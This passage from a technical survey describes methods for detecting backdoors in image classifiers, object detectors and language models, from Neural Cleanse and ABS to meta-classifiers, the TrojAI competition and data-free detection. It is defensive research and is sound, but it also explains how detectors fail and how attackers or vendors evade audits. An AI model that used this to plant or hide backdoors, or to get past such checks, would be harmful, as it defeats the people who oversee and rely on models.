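Like class-specific backdoors, hidden-trigger backdoors blur the division. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested whether spectral signatures could find 100 poisoned images in a class of 800. The defender knew which class was poisoned and could flag 135 images. For most pairs of source and target class, the method found none of the poisoned images, and for one pair it found almost half. Picking 135 images at random would have found about 17, so in most cases the method did worse than chance.

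Very small triggers can also make poisoned images hard to find. Guo and colleagues describe work by Xiang and others in which k-means failed to separate clean images from poisoned ones with a single altered pixel. The two groups did differ, but k-means was too crude to detect the difference. A more flexible clustering method, which sets the number of clusters automatically, found between 96.2% and 98.9% of the poisoned images when combined with a test on blurred images.

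*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examines backdoors that arise in ordinary training without anyone planting them. Activation clustering could not distinguish image sets containing triggered images from clean sets because their silhouette scores overlapped too much. Some clean sets scored higher than the sets with triggered images.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) treats the separation of poisoned and clean examples into two groups as an assumption about the attack. The assumption holds for many attacks, but an attacker who knows the defence can violate it, so finding no second group is weak evidence that a data set is clean. The paper also argues that no method can detect poisoned examples without some assumption of this kind.

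### What the defender must have

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SCAn's check of training data all need the poisoned examples, which someone who downloads a model without its training data does not have. That person could run activation clustering on their own clean images, but none of the clusters would contain poisoned examples.

STRIP needs only some clean images and the model's output probabilities, not the training data or the weights. But it works only once the model is in use, so none of these methods lets the user check a downloaded model before relying on it.

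## 2019 to 2021: reconstructing the trigger from a few clean images

A defender who downloads a model without its training data can still search for the trigger. This method, called trigger inversion, uses optimisation to find an input change that acts like a trigger. It usually needs the model's weights and some clean images, and the defender can run it before anyone deploys the model.

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) proposed running this search once for every class. Suppose the defender wants a single patch that makes a road-sign network label any sign "speed limit". In a clean network, the patch has to outweigh the features of every other kind of sign, so it usually has to be large. If the network has a backdoor with "speed limit" as its target, a patch the size of the trigger is enough. The target class should therefore stand out as needing the smallest patch.

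### How Neural Cleanse works

For each class t, the defender looks for a mask m and a pattern p that turn a clean image x into x′ by the same formula that describes a patch trigger. The search starts from arbitrary values of m and p and adjusts them step by step to minimise:

Σ L(M(x′), t) + λ Σ mᵢ

The first sum runs over the clean images. L is the cross-entropy, which here equals −log pₜ and falls towards zero as the network assigns the altered image a higher probability of belonging to class t. The second sum adds up the mask's values over all pixels, so it penalises large masks. The weight λ balances the two sums, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the final patch makes the network classify more than 99% of the clean images as class t.

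The mask can take any value from 0 to 1 so that the optimiser can change it gradually. A solid 4 × 4 patch has a mask size of 16. A pattern blended into a whole 32 × 32 image at a strength of 0.2 has a mask size of about 205, although a person may find it harder to notice.

The search produces one mask size per class, and the defender then checks whether any of them is abnormally small. Suppose the sizes for a model with ten classes are 100, 95, 105, 98, 102, 97, 103, 99, 101 and 20. Their median is 99.5. The distances from that median are 0.5, 4.5, 5.5, 1.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 79.5, and the median of these distances, known as the median absolute deviation, is 2.5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data, and gives 3.71. The anomaly index of the last class is then:

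|20 − 99.5| / 3.71 ≈ 21.4

Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. None of the other nine classes scores above 1.5. The mean and standard deviation would work less well because the outlier distorts both. Here they are 92 and 24.2, so the last class is only 3.0 standard deviations from the mean. With ten classes, a single outlier cannot score above 3 on that measure, however small its mask.

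According to Wang and colleagues, a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. But that probability applies to one class at a time. If the mask sizes of a clean model were independent and normally distributed, about one in five clean models with ten classes would have at least one class below the lower limit.

### What it found

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. In four of them, they planted a backdoor triggered by a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two were face recognition models from an earlier attack called Trojan Attack, whose triggers cover 7% of the image and activate particular neurons very strongly.

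| Model | Classes | Mask size of planted trigger | Mask size of reconstructed trigger | Other classes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0 |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 23 |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 1 |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0 |

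The highest index was above 3 in every backdoored model and below 2 in every clean counterpart. The two Trojan models have the same clean original, so the test included only five different clean models. With no false alarms among those five, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

The reconstructed triggers are smaller than the planted ones, and in the Trojan models they look different and appear elsewhere in the image. The penalty on mask size removes pixels that the backdoor doesn't need, and the network may not have learned the exact trigger. A defender therefore can't rely on the reconstruction to show what the attacker's trigger looks like.

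The reconstructed trigger activates many of the same neurons as the original. In the traffic-sign model, the neurons most closely linked to the backdoor had an average activation of 43 on clean images, 270 with the reconstructed trigger and 304 with the original. To repair the models, Wang and colleagues put the reconstructed triggers on some clean training images, kept the correct labels and briefly retrained each model. This cut the success rate of the original triggers from at least 97% to at most 6.7%.

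### Deciding which classes to search

Running a separate search for each class is slow. Each search on the YouTube Face model took 14.6 seconds on average, so searching all 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours. For the Trojan models, a full search could take up to 17 days.

Wang and colleagues noticed that the target class usually had one of the smallest masks after only a few steps. They therefore stopped the search early and finished it only for the 100 most suspicious classes, plus 100 randomly chosen classes to estimate the normal mask size. This took 1.3 hours for the YouTube Face model and still found the target. The method could miss the target class if its mask is not yet unusually small when the search is first stopped.

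K-Arm, which Shen and colleagues published in 2021, treats this choice as a bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who must divide a limited number of pulls between testing slot machines with unknown payouts and playing the best one so far. In K-Arm, each class is a machine and each pull is a short stretch of optimisation. The method spends most of its steps on the classes that look most promising but sometimes returns to others, so a class with poor early results can still catch up.

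The time saved could be much greater for class-specific backdoors, where the defender has to search pairs of source and target classes. The YouTube Face model has about 1.64 million such pairs, and searching all of them at 14.6 seconds each would take about 278 days.

### ABS: stimulating one neuron at a time

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, short for artificial brain stimulation, look for suspicious neurons before they search for a trigger. They assume that the network has learned the trigger as a strong feature and that a single neuron is enough to reveal it. Setting this neuron to the value that the trigger would produce should then raise the target class's logit for any image. The method works as follows:

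1. Run at least one clean image per class through the network and record the activations.
2. Vary the value of one neuron, keep the other neurons in its layer fixed, and record how each class's logit changes.
3. Repeat this for all neurons and images. For each neuron and class, note the smallest rise in the logit across images from other classes, because a trigger has to work on all of them.
4. Rank the neurons by how much more they raise their top class than the runner-up. A neuron that stands for an ordinary feature often raises several classes.
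5. For each of the top ten neurons, search for a small patch that activates it strongly and changes the rest of the layer as little as possible.
6. Put the patch on clean images that the search did not use, and calculate the share that the network assigns to the same class.

The search for a patch rules out harmless neurons. These usually respond to the same parts of an image as many other neurons, so a patch can't raise the activation of one without raising the others too. A neuron that carries the backdoor responds more independently.

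Liu and colleagues tested 177 backdoored and 144 clean models. The patches from backdoored models redirected between 77% and 100% of the test images. Among clean models, the highest share ranged from 5% to 80%, depending on the data set and type of network. For each combination of data set and network type, the backdoored models scored higher than the clean ones. But no single threshold separates the two groups across all combinations, so a defender would need clean models of the same kind for comparison.

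They also ran Neural Cleanse on the same models. With one image per class, it found the target class in 7% to 27% of the CIFAR-10 models whose trigger was a fixed pattern. With the full training set of 50,000 images, it did so in 60% to 73% of them. When the search uses only a few images, it can more easily find a small patch that makes the model assign all of them to a class other than the backdoor's target.

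The paper reports "detection accuracy" of 98% to 100% for ABS on the same CIFAR-10 models, but these figures aren't directly comparable with those for Neural Cleanse. The ABS figures are the average share of images that its patches redirected, while the Neural Cleanse figures are the share of models in which it named the right class.

ABS was faster than Neural Cleanse on models with many classes. It took 560 seconds on one type of traffic-sign network, compared with 30,200 for Neural Cleanse. On a face recognition model with 2,622 classes, ABS finished in about five hours, while Neural Cleanse had not finished after 96 hours. On ResNet110, a deep network with only the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the times were almost equal (1,270 seconds for ABS and 1,370 for Neural Cleanse), because ABS has to examine every neuron.

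The method's main weakness is that it relies on a single neuron. When Liu and colleagues trained backdoored models to spread the backdoor over several neurons, ABS still detected them, but it had to try 40 candidates instead of ten. They acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks could require several neurons to act together.

### Triggers that are not small

Neural Cleanse can only recognise a target class if the trigger is smaller than the patches that would redirect images in a clean model. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square to test how much smaller it has to be. On traffic signs, detection failed once the square was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit was 18% on handwritten digits and 39% on YouTube Face. They attribute the difference to the number of classes. With more classes, a patch usually has to be larger to redirect images from all of them, so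 a larger trigger can still be detected.

Liu and colleagues found a much lower limit on trigger size on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse detected every backdoor whose trigger covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those at 6%, and none with larger triggers. They describe this as consistent with the original Neural Cleanse paper, although the limits in that paper were about three times as high or more. The data sets and networks differ, so a limit measured on one model may not hold for another.

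The result also depends on the search's random starting values. In one CIFAR-10 model with a yellow rectangle as the trigger and "airplane" as the target, the search found something close to the rectangle 60% of the time and a shape that looked like a wing the other 40%. The wing also makes the network answer "airplane", but it isn't unusually small, so the class no longer stands out. Repeating the search from several starting points helps, but takes several times as much computation.

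Photo filters, which no fixed mask and pattern can reproduce, are also hard to find. Even with the full training data, Neural Cleanse found only 17% to 33% of the backdoors that Liu and colleagues planted with two Instagram filters. For these, ABS models the trigger as a simple transformation of the whole image that combines each pixel with the maximum, minimum and average of its surroundings, and searches for the weights. The reconstructed transformations redirected at least 90% of test images, but this formula cannot express more complex filters.

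The outlier test can also fail when the search succeeds. Wang and colleagues planted separate backdoors for several classes in one traffic-sign model. Once more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets, the small masks were too common to count as outliers. The search still reconstructed the right triggers, so a person looking at them might have become suspicious.

### Class-specific backdoors and natural features

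Both methods normally assume that the trigger works on images from every class. If the backdoor works only on images from certain classes, the patch needed to redirect images from every class may be as large as in a clean model.

Wang and colleagues suggest searching for a trigger separately for each pair of source and target classes, using only images from the source class. This worked in the one case they tried, a digit model with a single infected pair. They also mention a divide-and-conquer search that would need far fewer runs, but did not evaluate it. According to Liu and colleagues, ABS can probably detect class-specific backdoors too, but it needs more clean images and produces more false alarms.

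Searching single pairs of classes should produce more false alarms, because some classes are naturally similar. A 30 speed limit sign differs from an 80 sign mainly in one digit, so a small patch over that digit may make even a clean network classify one as the other. Such similarities matter less when the same patch also has to work on stop signs and warning signs.

In some clean CIFAR-10 models, ABS still found patches that redirected up to 80% of images to "deer". These patches looked like antlers. Most deer in the training images have antlers, so the models had learned to rely on them.

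Liu and colleagues ran into the same ambiguity when they scanned 30 models from a public repository. With the reconstructed patch added, one age-recognition model assigned 88.1% of test images to the age group 25 to 32. The next highest rate among the 15 age models was 57%. One gender model assigned 85.9% to "female", but other gender models had rates as high as 83%. Redirecting most images is much easier when there are only two classes. The age model is more suspicious, but nobody knew whether either model had a planted backdoor.

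*Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis from Purdue University, proposes reducing such false alarms by comparing the features that a reconstructed trigger activates with those that distinguish the real classes. The antlers, for example, should activate the features that distinguish real deer from other animals, whereas a yellow square need not. This comparison could help less with composite triggers, which consist of ordinary features.

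### Searching in feature space, or with very little data

FeatureRE (2022) targets filters and other triggers without a fixed pattern by searching features instead of pixels. It looks for the feature shift that triggered images have in common, so the trigger doesn't have to be a small patch.

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* compared FeatureRE with Neural Cleanse on 232 clean models and 1,350 backdoored models with many types of trigger. A backdoored model counted as detected only if the method identified the correct target class.

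| Data set | Neural Cleanse: true positives | Neural Cleanse: false positives | FeatureRE: true positives | FeatureRE: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 0% | 75.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.8% | 18.2% | 27.6% | 11.7% |
| GTSRB | 54.2% | 12.8% | 38.9% | 12.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 61.1% | 15.9% | 69.3% | 15.9% |

FeatureRE did better only on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. It still took about 14 hours per model there, compared with more than 24 for Neural Cleanse. These results come from a paper that proposes a competing detector, though it adjusted the thresholds of both methods for each data set and type of network. On GTSRB and TinyImageNet, it shortened both searches by examining only the presumed target class. The low scores suggest that searching among features doesn't by itself make inversion reliable on a broad mix of attacks.

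*DeBackdoor* (2025) addresses a different limit, the need for clean images and access to the weights. It searches families of possible triggers, such as patches and blended patterns, and scores each candidate by how often it redirects the few clean images available. This requires only the model's outputs. Restricting the search to set families makes it less likely to turn up a meaningless change that happens to redirect those few images, but the method can't reconstruct a trigger outside those families. Later detectors start from random noise instead of clean images.

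### Backdoors in object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and gives each box a class and a confidence score, rather than assigning one class to the whole image. ODSCAN (2024) adapts trigger inversion to such models by searching for a patch that turns objects of one class into another. To keep the search manageable, it assumes that the trigger is a local patch of a single colour and affects a particular pair of classes.

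Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, tested ODSCAN on three attacks that affect a whole scene at once. The trigger makes the detector miss every object, assign every object the wrong class, or report many objects that don't exist. They tested each attack on two data sets and two types of detector. In each of the twelve settings, they ran ODSCAN on 18 backdoored and 18 clean models.

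The method's accuracy was 50% every time because it classified every model as clean. When a backdoor makes all objects disappear, there is no target class to search for. Some of the triggers were also chessboard patterns, which a single colour can't reproduce. Increasing the number of search steps from 30 to 100 did not help.

Their own method, DistScan, does not reconstruct a trigger. An object detector first produces a large number of candidate boxes and then discards duplicates, a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS). DistScan counts how often each class appears among the candidates on clean images, before this step, and compares the shares with those in the training data. If Pₖ and Qₖ are the two shares for class k and Aₖ is their average, the difference is:

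JS = ½ Σ Pₖ log(Pₖ/Aₖ) + ½ Σ Qₖ log(Qₖ/Aₖ)

This is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the shares are identical. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of people and cars. If 52% of the candidates are people, the divergence is about 0.0002 (with natural logarithms), and if 80% are, it is about 0.05. A backdoor can shift the shares even when no trigger is present, because training on poisoned images makes the detector favour or avoid certain classes.

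DistScan had an average accuracy of 97.0% across the twelve settings. This figure is somewhat inflated because Wang, Zhao and colleagues chose each method's threshold to maximize accuracy on the test models. On further attacks and architectures, DistScan had an average ROC-AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.58 for the inversion method ODSCAN, which is slightly better than guessing.

DistScan also depends heavily on its settings. It ignores candidate boxes with a confidence below 0.0005. Raising this limit to 0.001 reduced its average accuracy from 95.4% to 67.6% for one type of detector on COCO, a data set with 80 classes. The defender needs the model's candidate boxes, some clean images and the class frequencies of the training data, but not the model's weights. Someone who downloads a detector without documentation may not know the class frequencies.

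## 2019 to 2026: training a classifier to recognise backdoored models

The methods described so far assume something about what a backdoor does, for example that a small patch is enough to trigger it. A defender can instead collect models known to be clean or backdoored and train a second classifier, called a meta-classifier, to tell them apart. Each data point for the meta-classifier is a whole model, just as each data point for a road-sign network is a photograph.

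The meta-classifier takes each model as a list of numbers, with every list the same length. Some designs build the list from the model's answers to a fixed set of inputs, and others build it from the model's weights. The defender no longer has to specify what a backdoor looks like, but must supply reference models containing backdoors similar to those an attacker might plant.

### MNTD: learning which questions to ask

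Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, classify models by their answers. Their method, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), needs a posterior for every class but no access to the weights. The defender also needs some clean data for the same task. In the experiments, this was 2% of the size of the full training set and did not overlap with the attacker's data. The method works as follows:

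1. Train 2,048 clean models on the small data set, each from different random starting weights.
2. Train 2,048 backdoored models on the same data, each with a randomly chosen trigger, target class and share of poisoned examples.
3. Create ten inputs of random noise, called queries. Feed them to every model and join each model's answers into one list. With ten classes, the list has 100 numbers.
4. Train a two-layer network to predict from this list whether a model is backdoored, and adjust the queries at the same time.
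5. Send the finished queries to the model under inspection and give its answers to the two-layer network.

For images, the random triggers in step 2 are either small patches, most of them partly transparent, or faint patterns blended into the whole image.

Step 4 minimises the following sum over both the queries X and the parameters θ of the two-layer network:

Σᵢ L(META(Rᵢ(X); θ), bᵢ)

Here Rᵢ(X) is the list of answers from reference model i, and bᵢ is 1 if that model is backdoored and 0 if it is clean. To improve a query, the defender calculates how changing each pixel would change the error. This requires the weights of the reference models, which the defender has because they trained those models. The defender doesn't need the weights of the model under inspection, only its answers to ten queries.

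Because the clean data set is small, the reference models are poor. On CIFAR-10, the clean ones were 39.3% accurate, compared with 61.3% for the clean models that the meta-classifier later had to classify. The reference models were still good enough to train a detector. Across nine combinations of data and attack, covering images, speech, electricity use and film reviews, MNTD had an average ROC-AUC of 0.97, with a low of 0.89 on film reviews. Neural Cleanse scored between 0.90 and 0.97 on digits and speech but only 0.54 and 0.57 on CIFAR-10.

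Xu and colleagues also tried a version that is trained only on clean models and flags any model that looks different. This would avoid guessing what attackers do, but the results were erratic. It scored almost 1 on blended patterns in the electricity data, 0.62 on digits with a patch, and no better than chance on film reviews.

Training all of MNTD's reference models for the digit task took about 14 hours on one graphics card, after which each inspection took 2.6 milliseconds. Neural Cleanse needed no such preparation but took 57 seconds per model, so MNTD saves time only if the defender inspects more than about 860 digit models. A platform that hosts models for many different tasks would need a new set of reference models for each one.

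### Universal Litmus Patterns

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, had published a similar method a few months earlier. They also optimise a small set of input images together with a classifier that takes the model's output logits as input. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels keeps the images smooth. During training, they randomly switch off parts of the reference models so that the images don't depend too closely on any one network.

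Inspecting a model requires no clean images, but preparing the patterns requires far more data than MNTD does, because Kolouri and colleagues trained about 2,000 networks per data set to nearly the best accuracy then possible. For CIFAR-10, they used 500 clean and 500 backdoored networks, 800 to train the detector and 200 to test it.

Each backdoor was class-specific, with one source class and one target class. The ROC-AUC was close to 1 on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, 0.96 on German traffic signs and 0.94 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The triggers in the test models never appeared in the reference models, but they were all small patches of the same size.

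Random noise images worked surprisingly well on handwritten digits, where clean and backdoored networks give different outputs for almost any input. They failed on the harder data sets and were less useful for lightly poisoned models. When Kolouri and colleagues reduced the number of poisoned digits to 1% of the clean ones, detection accuracy fell to almost 60% with noise but stayed above 95% with the optimised patterns.

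### How TrojAI tested detectors

Xu et al. and Kolouri et al. trained the models they used to test their own detectors. IARPA's TrojAI programme, announced in February 2019, gave these jobs to separate groups. Four research teams (ARM, ICSI, Peraton and SRI International) developed detectors, while NIST and three other laboratories built the models and ran the tests. Outside researchers could also submit detectors to a public leaderboard. In 2022, IARPA extended the programme to cover more kinds of AI and the repair of backdoored models.

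The programme ran in rounds, each with its own task and three sets of models. NIST published the training set with labels. It kept the test set on its own machines and ran the submitted detectors there without an internet connection, so teams could not examine the test models by hand and detection had to be automated.

A team could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so it could gradually tune its detector to the test set even without seeing the models. NIST used the holdout set to check for this. The number of models in Reese and colleagues' account shows how the rounds changed:

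| Round | Training | Test | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Sentiment of texts, March 2021 | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
| Malicious PDF files, December 2022 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 121 | 185 | 180 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | none |
| Language models, October 2024 | 11 | 136 | none |

The smaller training sets were partly deliberate. The organisers wanted detectors that could adapt to a new kind of model from a handful of examples, since a real defender would rarely have a thousand.

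For the early image rounds, NIST pasted artificial traffic signs onto street scenes and used coloured polygons and photo filters as triggers. Some polygons worked only on one source class, in one part of the image or in one colour. A single model could contain up to four triggers. NIST tried to make the models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples so that detectors would respond to the backdoors and not to ordinary weaknesses. It excluded models that missed the accuracy requirement, so accuracy varies less in the test sets than in a public repository.

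Rounds on repair needed a different measure from ROC-AUC. The organisers used fidelity, which multiplies the share of the attack that the repair removes by the share of accuracy that the model keeps:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

If a repair lowers the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, the fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For language models, the score on a general-knowledge test replaced accuracy. The leading entry in the language-model repair round had a fidelity of 0.52 in late December 2024.

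### Classifying the weights directly

Several TrojAI teams trained classifiers on models' weights instead of their answers. ICSI summarised each layer with simple statistics, such as the smallest, largest and average weight and the singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. It then trained a standard classifier on these summaries. The method needed no input data because it never ran the inspected model.

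An even simpler entry put all of a model's weights into one long list T and applied logistic regression, which gives each weight a fixed coefficient and adds up the results:

P(backdoored) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · T + b)))

The team first subtracted the weights of a reference model, leaving only the differences. It then selected the 25 most informative blocks of weights, and the 1,000 most informative weights within them. Without this selection, the classifier would find patterns by chance, because a model can have millions of weights and a round has only a few hundred models.

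The following table shows ROC-AUC scores from Reese and colleagues. The best other method varies by round.

| Round and task | Linear classifier | ICSI's weight statistics | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10: object detection | 0.96 | not given | 0.96 |
| 11: image classification | 0.99 | not given | 0.96 |
| 13: object detection | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14: agents moving through a grid | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
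| 15: question answering | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 16: agents in varied grids | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

In round 11, logistic regression beat every other method listed, in large part because NIST typically fine-tuned a published network, meaning it continued the network's training on a new task. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so weight number 5,000 has much the same function in every model fine-tuned from the same network, and a backdoor can leave a similar change in the same place.

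This doesn't work for networks trained from random starting weights, because the order of their hidden neurons is arbitrary. If two neurons swap places together with all their connections, the network computes the same function. So the weight that matters may be number 17 in one model and number 3,000 in another.

The team reduced the problem by sorting the weights in each block by size, so that the classifier compares the tenth-largest weight of one model with the tenth-largest of another. In tests on models from a separate 2022 competition, all trained from random starting weights, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit networks and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic-sign networks.

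On the fine-tuned models of round 11, sorting instead lowered the score for one type of network from 1.00 to 0.80, because it discards the positions of the weights. This drop is good evidence that the classifier had been relying on the models' common starting point. That is not the whole explanation, because the classifier also scored 1.00 without sorting on CIFAR-100 networks trained from random weights.

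A high score in such a round shows that the backdoored models shared something that the clean ones lacked, but not that this was the backdoor itself. NIST trained all the models in a round with similar tools, so the classifier could have picked up a side effect of how NIST produced the backdoored ones. Models downloaded from many sources share neither a starting point nor a training procedure, so a defender should expect lower scores on them.

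The linear classifier did little better than guessing in round 13, even though those models were also fine-tuned from a common starting point. The models were object detectors, whose backdoors can delete, add, move or relabel boxes, and one set of coefficients may not fit such different changes.

A weight classifier gives only a probability that a model is backdoored, while trigger inversion can produce a candidate trigger, which the defender can test on other images. One of the TrojAI teams therefore suggests screening many models quickly with a weight classifier, then using trigger inversion to examine the suspicious ones.

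### From image classifiers to language models

ICSI found that its detector was less accurate on larger models, even when the data set and type of trigger stayed the same. Learning a backdoor noticeably changes individual weights in a small network, but in a large one the change can be spread over many weights. ICSI is cautious about this trend because larger models also produce more features, so the detector needs more reference models.

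Reese and colleagues draw the same conclusion for the whole programme. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models with a good reference set, but became much less effective on large, complex ones. They consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially in the later rounds with larger models, even though it required more computation.

For language models, building a large reference set is itself a problem. The 24 models of April 2024 took up 305 gigabytes, or about 12.7 gigabytes each, more than 100 times as much as an average model from the first round. A set of 4,096 models, as in MNTD, would fill about 52 terabytes. (Some later classifiers examine only adapters, the small sets of weights that certain fine-tuning methods add to a language model.)

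Small test sets also make the scores coarse. If six of the 12 test models were backdoored, they would form only 36 pairs with the clean models, and ranking one pair wrongly would lower the ROC-AUC by almost 0.03.

NIST's first backdoored language models were easy to recognise for a different reason. NIST had trained them to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". Given only the word "mercury", the model would complete the phrase, because that sequence had appeared so often during fine-tuning. For later models, NIST used triggers that changed the meaning of the answer. One model answered the question correctly and then advertised an invented product related to it.

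This made the test more realistic, but the triggers were still exact words or phrases. Attackers can also use an abstract topic or the context of a conversation as a trigger. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for large language models and require too much computation, because there are so many possible inputs and such triggers are so subtle. They recommend that organisations have models tested by a dedicated team or certification body, check where models come from, filter inputs and monitor models in use.

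### Does the classifier recognise new attacks?

A meta-classifier may learn to recognise only the attacks in its reference set. Xu and colleagues tested for this by changing one thing at a time, either in the inspected models or in the data used to train the reference models. All the backdoored reference models had a single target class and learned the backdoor from poisoned data, and their triggers were either small patches or patterns over the whole image. The table gives MNTD's ROC-AUC after each change.

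| What was different | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (small patches) | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Large shapes, such as an apple or a heart | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| All-to-all backdoor | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Attacker modified a finished model | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Backdoor that becomes active after fine-tuning | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Reference models trained on a similar data set | 0.99 | 0.83 |

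New attacks made little difference to MNTD's performance, and it detected some of them better than the familiar patches. Using different data had a greater effect on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues also used reference models of five architectures to inspect cat-versus-dog classifiers of a sixth. The ROC-AUC was between 0.81 and 0.90, although using fewer reference models may have contributed to the lower scores.

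These results suggest that a meta-classifier can learn more than the shapes of particular triggers, but every attack in the table linked an added pattern to a wrong label. *TEN-GUARD* (Hossain and Oates, 2024) tested Universal Litmus Patterns on the more varied TrojAI models from June 2020 and reported a ROC-AUC of only 0.78 to 0.82, compared with 0.83 to 0.89 for its own method.

Moving a detector to another kind of AI is harder still. According to Reese and colleagues, detectors for image models often failed on language models, and the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt even the same general technique.

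An attacker who knew MNTD's queries and parameters could always get a backdoored model past it. Xu and colleagues therefore propose choosing the two-layer network's parameters at random, keeping them secret and tuning only the queries. Against attackers who knew everything except the random values, this version had an average ROC-AUC of 0.89 and a low of 0.76, for blended patterns on CIFAR-10.

### Mystery shopping for semantic backdoors

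Some backdoors need no added pattern. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) studies models whose backdoor is triggered by natural images from an unrelated category. One model, for example, recognises horses normally but also labels pictures of fruit and vegetables as horses.

One proposed test checks whether companies that train models for customers add backdoors to them. A consumer protection authority poses as a customer and orders a model to examine. The authority chooses the training data and knows the architecture and all the training settings. It can't train the same model and compare the weights, because small numerical differences make training hard to reproduce exactly.

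The authority instead trains 14 clean and 14 backdoored models of its own. It measures how differently two models respond to an image by the cosine distance between their logits z¹ and z²:

d = 1 − (z¹ · z²) / (‖z¹‖ ‖z²‖)

Logits of (4, 1, 0) are at a distance of 0 from (8, 2, 0), because both point in the same direction, and 0.53 from (1, 4, 0). In the version that Berta and colleagues prefer, the distance between two models is the standard deviation of d over a set of images. A model's score is its median distance from the clean models. A high score is suspicious, and the backdoored models are used only to set the threshold.

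This resembles the version of MNTD that learned only from clean models. But here the authority decides how the company should train the model, so there are fewer innocent reasons for the model to be different.

Berta and colleagues report Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. With ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, their method classified 26 of the 28 models correctly, a J of 0.86. J rose to 1 when the authority asked for adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to mislead it. K-Arm, which searches for small triggers, scored between −0.07 and 0.36 on the same models.

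With only 28 models, a measured J of 1 is compatible with a true value as low as 0.80. Berta and colleagues also chose their preferred settings after comparing 100 combinations on some of these models. On additional data sets, with ordinary training and test images, J was 0.43 for dog breeds and 0.50 for faces. Other sets of images gave better results on these data sets, but an authority would have to find out in advance which set to use.

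They then let some of the companies' models imitate a clean one to avoid detection. The best version of their method compared models on artificial images, generated to activate a class while looking unlike its normal examples. In a mixed test of 25 clean and 25 backdoored models, it reached a J of 0.72 with 180 reference models. Universal Litmus Patterns reached 0.28 with the same reference set, which was much smaller than the sets it was designed for. Berta and colleagues say it was also designed for reference and test models with the same triggers. Kolouri and colleagues had used different triggers for the two, but they never used natural images without an added pattern as triggers.

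The preparation takes about 100 times as much computation as training one model, though the authority can reuse the threshold as long as the test task stays secret. A company could also fail the test without planting a backdoor if it trained for fewer rounds than agreed. A company that recognises the authority's order can deliver a clean model and still plant backdoors in its real customers' models.

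## 2020 to 2023: detection without data, and FreeEagle

A model-sharing platform that receives only a model's weights cannot run Neural Cleanse or ABS, but it can generate its own inputs. It can use the weights to calculate how each number in an input affects the network's response, then adjust the input step by step until signs of a backdoor appear.

DF-TND (2020) generates whole images, starting from random noise. FreeEagle (2023) instead generates features and feeds them into the middle of the network.

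### DF-TND: recovering a trigger from noise

As Tang and colleagues had found with random pictures, a class-agnostic trigger works whatever else the image contains, so a search for it does not have to start from a picture of anything in particular. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, use this idea in DF-TND, short for data-free TrojanNet detector. The method works as follows:

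1. Create a number of random noise images.
2. For each image x, search for a mask m and a pattern p that make neurons in the last hidden layer respond as strongly as possible. The altered image x′ follows the same formula as a patch trigger.
3. Run x and x′ through the network and record how much the logit of each class rises.
4. Average the rises over all images. If the average for some class exceeds a threshold, flag the model and name that class as the target.

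The search in step 2 maximises:

Σ wᵢ rᵢ(x′) − λ Σ mⱼ

Here rᵢ(x′) is the activation of neuron i, and the second sum is the size of the mask. The weights wᵢ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the search adjusts them together with the mask and the pattern. Suppose three neurons have activations of 2, 3 and 50. Equal weights give an average of about 18, while putting all the weight on the third neuron gives 50. The search therefore shifts weight to the neurons that respond most strongly, so the defender doesn't have to pick them by hand.

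This formula doesn't include a target class, so DF-TND runs only one search per noise image and finds the target class afterwards from the logits. Neural Cleanse has to repeat its search for every class.

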